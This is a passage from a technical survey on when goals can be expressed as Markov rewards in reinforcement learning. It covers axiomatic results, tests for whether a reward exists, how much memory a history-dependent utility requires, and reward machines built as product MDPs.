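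No Markov reward with a fixed discount factor fits these numbers, though nothing about them looks irrational. To make waiting a step on the middle path worth 70, the reward for that step must be $70 - 80\gamma$. On the high path it must be $60 - 70\gamma$, which is smaller by $10(1-\gamma)$. So staying on the middle path forever has a higher value than staying on the high one, whatever the discount factor, although its utility should be lower by 50. At $\gamma = 0.9$ the values are −20 for the middle path and −30 for the high one. The numbers do fit if a multiplier that can vary replaces the fixed discount factor, with a reward of 25 and a multiplier of 0.5 for a step on the high path, and a reward of 0 and a multiplier of 0.875 for a step on the middle one.

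Pitis derives this form from seven axioms. Four correspond to von Neumann and Morgenstern's. The other three require that actions the agent will never get to take make no difference, that plans made before a step agree with preferences after it, and that the distant future eventually stops mattering. The preferences compare pairs of a state and a policy instead of finished histories because, Pitis argues, a finished history doesn't show the risks the agent took that happened to turn out fine.

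Some earlier economists had concluded that the multiplier can't exceed 1, because an agent could then repeat a step with a larger multiplier before a good outcome and raise the utility without limit. Pitis replies that the agent may not be able to repeat the step, just as a chess player can't play the same opening move forever. In a variant of the cliff example, the multiplier on the high path is 1.2, but an agent trying to stay there slides to the middle path in half of its attempts. If it keeps trying until it slips and then heads for the low path, its utility is 182.5. The history in which it never slips would have infinite utility, but that history has probability zero.

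For any discount factor below 1, Pitis also constructs a Markov reward that has the same optimal policy and gives it the same value in every state. In the cliff example, an agent that maximizes this reward correctly goes down to the low path at once, but the reward still wrongly ranks the middle path above the high one. An agent that learns imperfectly may therefore prefer the worse of two suboptimal policies.

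Bowling and colleagues reach a similar form with a single extra axiom, which they call temporal $\gamma$-indifference. It applies to every transition $t$ and all lotteries $A$ and $B$. With $q = 1/(1+\gamma(t))$, it requires that

$$q\,(t \cdot A) + (1-q)\,B \;\sim\; q\,(t \cdot B) + (1-q)\,A.$$

For example, if $\gamma(t) = 0.5$, a two-thirds chance of $t \cdot A$ and a one-third chance of $B$ must be as good as the same gamble with $A$ and $B$ swapped. This holds when putting $t$ first halves the difference in value between $A$ and $B$, because the outcome that starts with $t$ is twice as likely as the other. With the four standard axioms, the condition is necessary and sufficient for a Markov reward with a discount $\gamma(t)$ between 0 and 1 that may vary between transitions. Bowling and colleagues have published a version of the proof that can be verified by Lean, a proof checker.

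They also give an efficient procedure for finding the rewards. The designer compares gambles over single transitions and over each transition done twice in a row. Doing $t$ twice is worth $r(t) + \gamma(t)\,r(t)$, so dividing by the value of doing it once and subtracting 1 gives the discount. (This needs a transition whose reward isn't zero.)

The axiom is equivalent to memorylessness if $\gamma(t)$ can be any positive number, and to additivity if $\gamma(t)$ is always 1. The doubling game, with its multiplier of 2, satisfies Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh's axioms but not this one. However, Bowling and colleagues allow a discount of zero, as at the end of an episode. Strictly speaking, memorylessness excludes a zero discount because it turns a preference into indifference, but the agent then has nothing to remember because nothing later matters to it.

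The result holds in any environment, including those where the agent doesn't observe the state. Rewards depend on the agent's latest observation and action. An agent pursuing a goal that satisfies all five axioms may therefore still need memory, but only to keep track of the environment.

### Testing whether a reward exists

Abel and colleagues instead fixed the environment and the discount factor, considered only deterministic, memoryless policies, and studied three ways of stating a task. The designer can name a set of acceptable policies, order the policies from better to worse, or order all histories of a given length. The last option can express tasks such as "reach the goal safely within thirty steps or, failing that, a subgoal within twenty".

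Their two-state task, in which the agent must take a different action in each state, is a counterexample for all three. The set of acceptable policies contains only the two that vary the action. The ordering of policies ranks those two above the two that repeat an action. The ordering of two-step histories ranks those that contain both actions above those that repeat one. Abel and colleagues also show that changing the discount factor or the way the environment moves between states doesn't help.

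A Markov reward scores each state separately. If two optimal policies choose different actions in a state the agent visits, both actions are optimal there, whatever the agent does elsewhere. Any policy that combines actions from optimal policies in this way is therefore also optimal. For example, four policies satisfy the task "always move in the same direction" in a grid, one for each direction. A reward that made all four optimal would make every direction optimal in every square, so wandering aimlessly would also be optimal.

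A second counterexample is less convincing. In it, the designer accepts only one policy, but the agent never reaches the state where that policy differs from an unacceptable one, so no reward can separate the two. Bowling and colleagues don't count this as a goal, since both policies lead to the same histories. They agree that the two-state task is a real limitation and trace it to a violation of their new axiom.

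Some tasks become expressible if acceptable policies may differ in value, as long as each is better than every unacceptable policy. Suppose that in the two-state environment every policy is acceptable except "always take the second action". Any reward that makes the other three policies equally good makes this one equally good too. But rewarding the second action less than the first in both states makes this policy worse than the other three, as required.

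For any finite environment and any of the three kinds of task, an algorithm can find a suitable reward or show that none exists. A policy's value is the sum of the rewards weighted by its occupancy measure, so requiring one policy to be better than another gives a linear inequality with the rewards as unknowns. The algorithm solves these inequalities by linear programming. For a set of acceptable policies, it compares each one only with policies outside the set that differ from it in a single state. These comparisons are enough because any other policy can be improved one state at a time until it is optimal, and one of the policies along the way must be among those already compared.

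The running time is polynomial in the size of the task as the designer states it, but that statement can be very large. With 20 states and three actions there are about 3.5 billion deterministic memoryless policies, so a full ordering of them is unmanageable as an input. If the rewards can take only the values 0 and 1, deciding whether any reward fits an ordering of policies is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. The same task may also need different rewards in different environments. Abel and colleagues describe two environments in which the same actions have opposite effects, and a task that a reward can express in each of them but no single reward can express in both.

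To see how common the problem is, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting and ran the test. The standard environment had four states, three actions, a discount factor of 0.95 and two acceptable policies. They varied six features, including the number of states, the discount factor and the randomness of the environment. In nearly every setting, some tasks had no suitable reward. More tasks had one when acceptable policies were allowed to differ in value, and fewer did as the acceptable policies grew in number or became less alike.

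The menu rule explains much of this. If two acceptable policies differ in two or more visited states, making both optimal also makes unwanted combinations of their choices optimal. Each of the 81 policies in the standard environment differs from eight others in exactly one state. If the agent reaches every state under every policy, a random pair therefore has only a one in ten chance of being expressible with equal values. Because the sets were random, unlike people's goals, the proportions don't show how often a real task would be inexpressible.

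A second experiment used a small grid with a goal, a fire and a 35% chance of slipping sideways. The two acceptable policies were very cautious and relied on slipping to make progress when next to the fire. Over 50 runs of 250 episodes, a standard learning algorithm quickly found one of them when given the reward the test had produced. When given the usual reward of 1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, it settled on slightly different behaviour. Abel and colleagues note that neither behaviour is necessarily better, since the two rewards express different aims.

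The main theorem shows only that some finite environments have an inexpressible set of acceptable policies. Abel and Ho restate it as if every finite environment had one. That is false because, in an environment with a single state, a reward of 1 for each acceptable action expresses any set of acceptable policies.

### Seventeen ways of stating an objective

If Markov rewards can't express a goal, the designer can use another formalism, but Subramani and colleagues found no clear replacement. For every pair of their 17 formalisms, they proved whether each one can express every ordering of policies that the other can. They compared orderings, not just best policies, because training often stops before it reaches the best policy, which is also when the cliff example goes wrong.

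Five of the formalisms are mutually incomparable, meaning that each can express an ordering that none of the other four can:

- Reward machines change a discounted return only slightly when the policy changes slightly. The other two formalisms for long runs can jump. An agent with a one-in-a-thousand chance of choosing $b$ at each step satisfies "never $b$" with probability 0, and an agent that never chooses it does so with probability 1.
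- A formula of linear temporal logic is either true or false on a history, so it can't put three deterministic policies in strict order if the environment is deterministic as well.
- The long-run average reward ignores any finite beginning. Two policies that behave the same from step 1,000 onwards always tie.
- Regularised reinforcement learning adds a term that depends on the policy's action probabilities, and can for example reward randomness itself.
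- A nonlinear function of the expected return can express "succeed at least half the time" with no credit for doing better. Not even an arbitrary history utility can do this, because a higher chance of a better history always raises expected utility.

Applying a function to each history's return before averaging is exactly as expressive as using an arbitrary history utility. With suitable rewards and a suitable discount factor, no two histories have the same return, so the function can map each return to the utility of its history. This construction is useful in proofs, but it encodes the entire past in the digits of one number. Subramani and colleagues suspect that none of the most expressive formalisms is tractable to optimise, and they leave the trade-off between expressiveness and tractability to future work.

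Their comparison covers only constant discount factors and stationary policies, which choose actions from the current state alone. They chose stationary policies because common learning algorithms produce them, and they expect many but not all of the results to carry over to agents with memory. Their theorem that two policies with the same occupancy measure produce the same distribution over histories does not carry over. The agent that always picks a mixed pair of fruit and the agent that always picks a matched pair both need memory, and they have the same occupancy measure but different distributions over histories.

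Comparing only memoryless policies can also hide a goal's need for memory. If a coin flip decides the first fruit, every memoryless policy succeeds half the time, so a reward of zero everywhere ranks these policies correctly. By this standard a Markov reward expresses the goal, even though an agent with one bit of memory would succeed every time.

### Enlarging the state

Defenders of the reward hypothesis answer all the counterexamples by putting the relevant part of the past into the state. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh suggest this for goals that break memorylessness. Bowling and colleagues develop the idea by separating the designer's observations from the agent's. The designer may see more than the agent, and the designer's record may include a finite-state machine that tracks past events. If the designer's preferences satisfy the axioms with respect to this record, a Markov reward exists.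 On this view, the two-state task and the fruit task are counterexamples only because their states leave out relevant history.

The reply is mathematically correct, but there are two objections to it. One is that it may make the hypothesis trivial. On a run of fixed length, a state that contains the whole prefix turns any history utility into a Markov reward, so no goal with a utility could be a counterexample. Abel and colleagues avoid this by taking the environment and its states as given. Haskell defines preferences relative to an explicitly chosen system of states, which can include the full history. A decision maker can then rank the same plan differently after a traumatic past than after an elating one.

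The other objection, from Abel and colleagues, is that rewards based on the whole history may not be a reasonable target for learning, because the number of cases grows very quickly with the length of the history. The agent also has to observe or remember whatever the designer adds to the state. Suppose the designer's machine records which fruit the coin picked and gives a reward of 1 for the other one. The reward is Markov once the state includes this record, but an agent that can't see or remember the first fruit still succeeds only half the time.

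How much must be added to the state depends on the goal. Pitis describes a way to add no more than necessary, by merging two histories if they end in the same state and the ranking of all future policies is the same after either one. For the fruit task, this leaves one bit to remember. Pitis warns that for other goals there may be uncountably many merged states, even if the environment has only finitely many states. If there are also finitely many actions, the merged states are countable because there are at most as many of them as finite histories, but there can still be infinitely many.

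## How much of the past a utility requires the agent to remember

Enlarging the state lets a Markov reward express more goals but also makes the problem bigger. In *Rewarding Behaviors* (1996), Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove attached to each environment state a label that summarises the relevant history. They wrote that finding a small set of labels by hand takes "considerable cleverness", so they built an algorithm that derives the labels from a logical description of the rewards. When the goal is a history utility, a simple test determines whether two prefixes can share a label.

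### The merging test

Let $h$ and $h'$ be two prefixes that end in the same environment state. The agent can treat them as one if there are numbers $a$ and $b$, with $b > 0$, such that

$$U(h' \cdot \tau) = a + b\,U(h \cdot \tau)$$

for every continuation $\tau$. Mathematicians call this a positive affine transformation. The numbers may differ from one pair of prefixes to another, but they have to be the same for all continuations. On a run of fixed length, the step number counts as part of the state, so only prefixes of equal length can merge.

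In the doubling game, a player who has doubled the stakes passes the test against one who hasn't, with $a = 0$ and $b = 2$. In the fruit task, a first apple fails the test against a first pear, because the only values that fit are $a = 1$ and $b = -1$.

By von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, an agent has the same preferences over all gambles on continuations after two prefixes exactly when its utilities after one are a positive affine transformation of its utilities after the other. Ranking the continuations in the same order is not enough. Suppose three continuations are worth 0, 6 and 10 after $h$, and 0, 4 and 10 after $h'$. An even gamble between the worst and the best is worth 5 in both cases, so the agent should choose the middle continuation over the gamble after $h$, but the gamble after $h'$. The memorylessness axiom of Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh requires the agent to have the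 same preferences over gambles after all prefixes that end in the same state.

To see why merging is safe, take any plan for what to do after $h$, whatever happens, and follow it after $h'$ instead. Both prefixes end in the same state and the environment is Markov, so every continuation has the same probability as before. Averaging over continuations gives

$$\mathbb{E}\,[U(h' \cdot \tau)] = a + b\,\mathbb{E}\,[U(h \cdot \tau)].$$

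Because $b$ is positive, a plan that is best after $h$ is also best after $h'$, so an agent that can't tell the two prefixes apart loses no utility.

If $h$ and $h'$ merge, they still merge after each is extended by the same action and next state. Anything that can follow the longer prefixes is already part of a continuation of $h$ and $h'$, so the same $a$ and $b$ still work. The agent can therefore compute its new class from its old class and the latest step, and can forget everything else.

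The agent therefore needs at most as many memory states as there are classes. Since it also sees the environment state, it can reuse the same memory states in different environment states, and the largest number of classes at any one environment state is enough. Similarly, *Policy Gradient Methods for Non-Markovian Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, for history-dependent rewards, a policy can rely on a summary of the past without loss if the summary, together with the current action, contains everything in the history that is relevant to the current reward and the next observation.

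The bound holds on finite runs, and on endless runs if the utility is continuous. Without continuity it can fail. Suppose an agent picks a fruit at every step forever, and the utility is 1 if it picks both apples and pears infinitely often, and 0 otherwise. No finite prefix affects the utility, so all prefixes fall into one class. But an agent that always does the same thing in the same state will pick the same fruit forever and get 0. To get 1, an agent has to alternate, which takes one bit of memory, or choose at random.

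### Finite automata and machines that emit rewards

The test is related to the Myhill–Nerode theorem, which John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved in the 1950s. The theorem is about finite automata, which are machines with a fixed, finite set of states that read a string one symbol at a time and then accept or reject it. For a given set of strings, two strings are equivalent if adding the same ending to both always gives either two strings in the set or two outside it. A finite automaton can recognise the set if and only if there are finitely many equivalence classes, and the smallest deterministic automaton that does so has exactly one state per class. For example, adding a digit $d$ to the end of a binary number $x$ gives $2x + d$, whose remainder when divided by 3 depends only on $d$ and the remainder of $x$. A machine that recognises the numbers divisible by 3 therefore needs to track only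 the remainder, which takes three states.

If acceptable strings have utility 1 and all others 0, Myhill–Nerode equivalence is the merging test with $a = 0$ and $b = 1$. Allowing other values of $a$ and $b$ lets the agent forget a little more. Once it has succeeded or failed for good, its actions can't change the utility, so it can forget which happened. An automaton has to keep track of the difference because it must still accept the string in one case and reject it in the other.

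The environment can also rule out the continuations in which two prefixes would lead to different rewards. Thiébaux and colleagues give an example in which the agent earns a reward whenever $q$ is true and $p$ was true two steps earlier. In one state $q$ can never become true again, so the agent no longer needs to keep track of $p$ once it gets there. They merge prefixes that end in the same state and lead to equal rewards however the run continues, and prove that this gives the smallest equivalent MDP.

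A machine that emits rewards needs an amount of memory between what the agent needs and what the automaton needs. Suppose its undiscounted rewards must add up to the utility, and $h$ and $h'$ leave it in the same memory state. It then emits the same rewards after both histories on any continuation $\tau$, so the two totals can differ only by what it emitted before. The difference $U(h' \cdot \tau) - U(h \cdot \tau)$ is therefore the same for every $\tau$, so $b$ must be 1. If a player can double the stakes in each of twenty rounds before a final round, the machine needs 21 memory states to track the number of doublings. The player needs only one state because it only has to play the final round well.

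Two prefixes can also be merged if their utilities differ by the same constant for every continuation. Each telescoping reward is the change in a forecast of utility, so a constant in both forecasts cancels. The rewards after merged prefixes are then the same, as long as the reference policy does the same thing after each prefix.

Discounting relaxes the condition slightly, because the same future rewards count for less after a longer prefix. If $h'$ is three steps longer than $h$, the machine can merge them with $b = \gamma^3$.

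### Counting and reversal

Now suppose $n$ fruits are picked at random while the agent watches, and the agent then picks $n$ more. The utility is 1 if the basket ends with as many apples as pears, and 0 otherwise. With $n = 1$, this is the task in which a coin flip determines the first fruit.

If chance has picked $k$ apples, the agent succeeds by picking exactly $n - k$. The order of the first $n$ fruits doesn't matter, so all prefixes with the same $k$ merge. Prefixes with different counts $k$ and $k'$ can't merge, because picking $n - k$ apples succeeds after $k$ and fails after $k'$, while picking $n - k'$ fails after $k$ and succeeds after $k'$, so $b$ would have to be negative. Since $k$ can be anything from 0 to $n$, there are $n + 1$ classes.

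The agent needs no more memory at any other step. After chance has made $i$ picks, there are $i + 1$ possible counts. When the agent has $r$ picks left, there are $r + 1$ counts from which it can still succeed, plus one class for baskets from which it can no longer succeed.

For the second task, chance shows the agent $n$ binary symbols, and the agent has to repeat them in reverse order. The utility is 1 if it gets every symbol right and 0 otherwise. Each string has exactly one correct answer, and no two strings have the same one. By the argument used for the fruit, no two strings merge, so there are $2^n$ classes. (Repeating the symbols in their original order would take just as many.)

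| $n$ | Classes for counting | Bits | Classes for reversal | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 6 | 3 | 32 | 5 |
| 20 | 21 | 5 | 1,048,576 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 1,001 | 10 | about $10^{301}$ | 1,000 |

If $n$ has no limit, no fixed number of memory states is enough for every $n$ in either task. *Counting Reward Automata* (Bester, Rosman and colleagues, 2023) uses a counting task of this kind. An agent on a grid observes the letter A a number of times that varies between episodes, then B once, and must then observe C as many times as it observed A. No machine with a fixed, finite set of states can score this task correctly for every number of As, but a machine with a single counter can.

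The memory required can stay bounded even if the run never ends. Thiébaux and colleagues mention rewards that depend on whether some condition held exactly $k$ steps ago. The agent then has to remember whether it held at each of the last $k$ steps, which takes $k$ bits, or $2^k$ memory states, for a run of any length.

### States and bits

A memory with $m$ states takes $\log_2 m$ bits, rounded up. The reversal task with 20 symbols therefore needs over a million memory states but only 20 bits. Whether the number of states or the number of bits matters depends on how the agent stores its policy.

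A lookup table has a separate row for every combination of environment state and memory state. For the agent's first answer, that means 21 rows in the counting task and 1,048,576 in the reversal task. The agent has to learn each row separately, because experience with one string doesn't change the rows for the others. If all strings are equally likely, more than a third will not have appeared after a million episodes.

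Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues (2025), in *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning*, measure memory by the size of this table. They show that a machine with counters needs a number of configurations that grows at least as fast as $2^n$ to recognise a binary string of length $n$ followed by a marker and the same string reversed. Two different strings must leave the machine in different configurations, since otherwise it would accept the same ending after both. Recognising a string of zeros followed by equally many ones takes only linearly many configurations. The exponential bound still holds if the memory is spread over several counters or a stack. A stack of 20 binary symbols, for example, can have over a million different contents.

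A program can store the symbols and read them back from the end with a short loop, so it doesn't need a row for each string. The same loop works for 20 symbols or 20 million, and the memory grows by one bit per symbol. Reversing a million symbols therefore takes a million bits, while counting a million fruits takes only 20. A neural network also stores its memory as numbers instead of as a row in a table, so the number of bits is usually a better guide than the number of rows to how large the network must be, although training may not find a solution that uses those bits well.

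*Minimal Markovization via Stable Quotients in Holonomy-Cover Decision Processes* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with smaller tables. In its environments, a hidden mode affects only the rewards, and every visible step changes the mode in a fixed way, so if the agent knows the initial mode, the reward is a function of the visible history. The paper's algorithm groups modes into classes, first separating those that give different immediate rewards. It then splits any class in which the same step would take different members to different classes, and repeats this until no class needs splitting. In one environment, the algorithm reduced 216 combinations of visible state and mode to 25, and each of the 24 further mergers tested lost information about rewards or transitions.

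In a second environment, the agent goes around two loops in varying order and must then choose one of three answers, and the right answer depends on the order. A learner with a table for the complete history used about 1,000 memory states and succeeded 69% of the time. One that only counted the loops succeeded 54% of the time, and did no better than chance on pairs of histories with the same loops in a different order. A learner that tracked the class needed three memory states and always succeeded, but it had first learned how to update the class through 216 extra interactions with a simulator that could return to earlier situations.

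An agent needs one memory state per class to get the best possible score, but the number of classes doesn't show how much the agent loses with less memory. With 10 bits of memory for 20 random binary symbols, an agent can get the whole string right with probability at most 1/1,024. If the utility were instead the fraction of symbols it gets right, there would still be $2^{20}$ classes, but the agent could store ten symbols, guess the others and average 75%.

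### Memory for scoring and memory for acting

An agent can often act well with less memory than it takes to score its history. Suppose a lorry must deliver its load with no more than two damaged parcels. On the first leg, between zero and three parcels get damaged at random, and the driver sees how many. The driver then takes either the main road, which always damages one more, or the back road, which damages either none or two more with equal probability. The environment state records only the lorry's location.

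| Damaged so far | Utility if 0, 1 or 2 more break | Chance of success, main road | Chance of success, back road |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

A machine that outputs the utility at the end needs four memory states, one for each row. The merging test leaves three classes, because the utilities after zero and after three damaged parcels differ by a constant. The driver needs only two memory states, one for exactly two damaged parcels and one for any other number. The driver's preferences after no damage differ from those after one damaged parcel, but the main road is a best choice in both cases. If the first leg never damaged exactly two parcels, the driver could always take the main road and would need no memory.

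The smallest memory for acting is harder to find, because sharing a best action doesn't divide prefixes into separate classes. An undamaged load can share a memory state with one damaged parcel, because the main road is best for both, or with two damaged parcels, because the back road is best for both. But one damaged parcel and two can't share a state, so the designer has to search over possible groupings. *How to Play Optimally for Regular Objectives?* (Bouyer, Fijalkow and colleagues, 2022) studies this problem for win-or-lose goals in games against an opponent. An automaton that recognises the goal always provides enough memory to play optimally, but a smaller memory may be enough. The paper proves that checking whether a proposed memory is enough in every game takes polynomial time, while deciding whether a sufficient memory of a given size exists is NP-complete.

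An opponent can even reduce the need for memory. If an opponent decided how many parcels broke on the back road, the driver could never be sure of success there after two damaged parcels. The main road would then be a best choice in every row for a driver who cares only about guaranteed success.

Two histories that share a best action now may still need separate memory states, because their best actions may differ later. In the counting task with $n = 2$, the agent may need one apple or two. It can pick an apple first in both cases, but it must remember which case it is in to know what to pick next. Zhang and colleagues prove a lower bound for the simplest situation: if every class can occur and no two classes at some environment state share a best action, an optimal agent needs at least one memory state for each class. The counting task doesn't meet this condition, but it still needs all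 $n + 1$ memory states. From the start of the agent's turn, its picks depend only on its memory and the step number, so if it stored two counts as the same memory state, it would pick the same number of apples for both, which can't be right.

Some of those counts may never occur. If the 20 fruits delivered by chance came in pairs of the same kind, the number of apples would always be even, and 11 memory states would be enough for the agent. It could remember the number of pairs of apples and pick all the apples it needed before any pears. A scoring machine would still need 21 states, because it has to give the right score for agents that mix apples and pears in any order. The translation into an MDP that Thiébaux and colleagues attribute to Bacchus and colleagues must also keep enough history to determine the reward under any policy. Some planning algorithms keep less history by dropping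 variables while they compute a policy, such as one that tracks a situation a good policy would never bring about because doing so would lose too much reward.

Sometimes the agent has to keep a long record but needs to consult only a little of it at a time. In one of the tasks that Varricchione and colleagues use, the agent must retrace its path through a maze. The record contains the whole path, but the next move depends only on the latest step not yet retraced.

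The difference between scoring and acting also limits what an observer can learn from behaviour. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026) tries to infer a reward machine from an agent's policy. Several machines can make the same policy optimal. The paper calls these policy-equivalent and looks for one with the fewest states. An observer who saw the lorry driver take the back road only after exactly two damaged parcels could explain this with a two-state machine, and could not tell that the customer was counting to three.

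## Reward machines: adding a finite memory to the state

If a goal divides history prefixes into finitely many classes, a designer can describe the classes with a finite-state machine and run it alongside the environment. The agent then plans or learns as if the machine's state were part of the environment's state. This turns a decision process with non-Markovian rewards into an ordinary MDP. The earliest methods derived the memory from a logical formula.

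### Deriving the memory from a formula

Bacchus and colleagues wrote rewards in a version of linear temporal logic that refers only to the past. A formula is true or false of a prefix, and the agent receives a fixed reward at every step where the formula is true. Let $C$ mean that someone requests coffee and $G$ that the agent delivers it. The formula "$G$, and $C$ at some point in the past" rewards every delivery after the first request, so one request would pay for coffee forever. To reward only the first delivery after a request, the designer can write

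$$G \wedge \ominus(\neg G \;\mathsf{S}\; C),$$

where $\ominus$ means "at the previous step" and $\mathsf{S}$ means "since". The formula is true if the agent delivers coffee now and, as of the previous step, there had been a request with no delivery since.

The algorithm works backwards from the formula to find what the agent must remember. Whether the reward is due depends on whether $\neg G \;\mathsf{S}\; C$ was true one step ago. This subformula is true at any step with a request, and at any step without a delivery if it was true the step before. The agent can therefore track it with one bit, updated at every step.

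In another of their examples, the agent earns a reward when $Q$ is true and $P$ was true two steps earlier. The environment has four states, one for each combination of $P$ and $Q$. Remembering the previous two values of $P$ in every state would give 16 enlarged states, but 12 are enough. When $Q$ is false, no reward is due, so the agent needs to remember only the previous value of $P$.

The simplest version of the algorithm keeps one bit for every part of the reward formulas. If the formulas have total length $L$, each environment state splits into at most $2^L$ enlarged states, and another step can merge any that are interchangeable. A second version produces the smallest process directly, but its preprocessing can take exponentially many rounds.

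Both versions build the whole enlarged process before planning starts. This wastes computation for planners that search forward from the starting state, because they often visit only a small part of the process. Thiébaux and colleagues therefore used a logic that refers to the future and has a special symbol for receiving a reward. After each step of the search, their planner rewrites the formula to state what remains to be satisfied. The rewritten formula serves as the memory state, so the planner creates memory states only for prefixes it reaches. The resulting process can be larger than necessary, because the planner cannot use unexplored parts of the environment to determine that two prefixes can share a memory state.

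### Building the product process

Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, let the designer write the machine directly. A reward machine has a finite set of memory states $U$, a starting state $u_0$ and possibly some terminal states that end the run. A labelling function $L$ turns each step of the environment into a set of labels, such as "request" or "delivery". Two further functions give the next memory state and the reward:

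$$u' = \delta_u\big(u, L(s,a,s')\big), \qquad r = \delta_r\big(u, L(s,a,s')\big).$$

In a more general version, each memory state has its own Markov reward function, which can include terms such as a penalty for energy use. A machine with a single memory state then gives an ordinary Markov reward.

The goal "deliver coffee only if someone requested it and has not yet received it" needs two memory states:

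| Memory state | Labels at this step | Next memory state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing owed | No request | Nothing owed | 0 |
| Nothing owed | Request | Coffee owed | 0 |
| Coffee owed | No delivery | Coffee owed | 0 |
| Coffee owed | Delivery, no new request | Nothing owed | 1 |
| Coffee owed | Delivery and new request | Coffee owed | 1 |

A second request while coffee is already owed changes nothing.

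Suppose a robot works in a kitchen and an office, and at each step a bell rings with probability 0.1 to request coffee. The environment state records which room the robot is in, whether it has a cup of coffee, and whether the bell is ringing now, which makes $2 \times 2 \times 2 = 8$ states. The robot can wait, change rooms, fill a cup in the kitchen or hand it over in the office.

To build the product process, the designer first pairs every environment state with every memory state, which gives 16 pairs. The run starts in the environment's starting state with nothing owed. The probability of each transition comes from the environment, and the machine determines which memory state goes with it:

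$$P'\big((s',u') \mid (s,u),a\big) = \begin{cases} P(s' \mid s,a) & \text{if } u' = \delta_u\big(u, L(s,a,s')\big),\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

For example, suppose the robot is in the office with a cup, coffee is owed, and the robot hands the cup over. The bell stays silent with probability 0.9, leaving nothing owed, and rings with probability 0.1, in which case coffee is owed again. The reward is 1 in both cases. If nothing were owed before the handover, the same action would have the same effects on the environment, but the reward would be 0.

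Finally, the designer can delete pairs that never occur. Coffee is always owed when the bell is ringing, so the four pairs that combine a ringing bell with "nothing owed" are impossible if the run starts in silence. That leaves 12 states, compared with 8 without the memory.

The reward is Markov in the product process, so the Bellman equation applies and some memoryless policy over the pairs is optimal. In the original environment, this policy is a finite-memory policy. A robot with a cup in the silent office should hand over the cup if coffee is owed and otherwise keep it for the next request. The eight original states don't distinguish these two situations.

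### How large the automaton can get

Many goals are easier to write as a formula than as a machine. Brafman, De Giacomo and Patrizi (2018), in *LTLf/LDLf Non-Markovian Rewards*, translate each formula about finite histories into an automaton and combine the automata with the environment in the same way. The formulas can use LTL over finite histories (LTLf) or a richer logic, LDLf, which includes regular expressions and can describe anything a finite automaton can recognise. For example, LTLf cannot express "the switch has been pressed an even number of times", even though tracking this takes only two memory states.

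Their construction normally gives a reward whenever the history so far satisfies a formula. To score only the complete history, the designer adds a "stop" action that ends the run and makes a new proposition, "done", true. The designer then replaces each formula $\varphi$ with "done and $\varphi$". This turns a history utility made up of such formulas into a reward at the final step.

The translation has two stages, and each can cause exponential growth. The first produces a nondeterministic automaton, which may have several possible moves for the same input and accepts a history if any series of moves ends in an accepting state. Its states are sets of subformulas that the rest of the history must satisfy, and a formula with $k$ subformulas has up to $2^k$ such sets. An agent needs a deterministic automaton, because its memory must be in exactly one state at each step. The second stage builds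 one whose states are the sets of states the nondeterministic automaton could be in. If the nondeterministic automaton has $N$ states, the deterministic one can have up to $2^N$. Since $N$ can itself be exponential in the length of the formula, the final automaton can be doubly exponential in that length.

A guest list shows both kinds of growth. Suppose visitors to a building show badges with codes of $n$ bits, one after another. At closing time someone calls out a code, and the history is good if one of the badges had that code. In LTL this is

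$$\mathsf{F}\Big(\mathit{badge} \wedge \bigwedge_{i=1}^{n}\big[\big(\mathsf{X}^i b \wedge \mathsf{F}(\mathit{call} \wedge \mathsf{X}^i b)\big) \vee \big(\mathsf{X}^i \neg b \wedge \mathsf{F}(\mathit{call} \wedge \mathsf{X}^i \neg b)\big)\big]\Big).$$

Here $\mathsf{F}$ means "now or later", $\mathsf{X}^i$ means "$i$ steps later", and $b$ means that the current bit is 1. The labels *badge* and *call* mark the step just before a code begins. The formula requires some badge's code to match the called code in every bit, and its length grows only as $n^2$.

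A nondeterministic automaton can guess which badge will match and store only that badge's code, which takes at most a small multiple of $n\,2^n$ states. A deterministic automaton can't guess, so it must record which of the $2^n$ codes have appeared. This takes at least $2^{2^n}$ states, one for each possible set of codes, because any two sets differ in some code, and the automaton must give different answers for them if that code is called.

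| Bits per code | Possible codes | Memory states needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 3 | 8 | 256 |
| 4 | 16 | 65,536 |
| 5 | 32 | about 4.3 billion |

The past-only logic of Bacchus and colleagues avoids the second exponential, but its formulas may have to be longer. A past-only formula of length $L$ needs at most $2^L$ memory states per environment state, so a formula for the guest list must have length at least $2^n$.

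Brafman and colleagues point out that the automata are usually of manageable size in practice. The agent can also build the automaton as it goes, creating only the memory states it reaches. More often, the automaton grows because there are many separate goals. If the robot serves ten offices, each with its own bell, ten two-state machines combine into $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ memory states. Brafman and colleagues prove that if each automaton is as small as possible and the designer keeps the rewards of the different formulas distinct, the combined automaton is also as small as possible.

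### Learning every memory state at once

An agent that doesn't know the environment's probabilities can learn in the product process with any standard algorithm. In Q-learning, for example, it keeps an estimate $Q(s,u,a)$ of the best return it can get after taking action $a$ in environment state $s$ and memory state $u$. After each step, it moves the estimate for the action it took towards the reward it received plus the discounted value of the next state. But it has to learn how to get around the building separately for each memory state.

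Toro Icarte and colleagues remove much of this repetition by giving the agent access to the machine. The effect of an action on the environment doesn't depend on the memory state, and the machine determines what the reward and next memory state would have been for any starting memory state. After one real step from $s$ to $s'$, the agent can therefore make an update for every memory state $\bar u$:

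$$Q(s,\bar u,a) \leftarrow Q(s,\bar u,a) + \alpha\Big[\bar r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',\bar u',a') - Q(s,\bar u,a)\Big].$$

Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate, and $\bar r$ and $\bar u'$ are the reward and next memory state that the machine gives for $\bar u$. If the robot hands over a cup nobody ordered, it receives a reward of 0 but learns that the same action would have earned 1 if coffee had been owed. With a table of estimates, the method still converges to an optimal policy as long as the agent keeps trying every action in every state.

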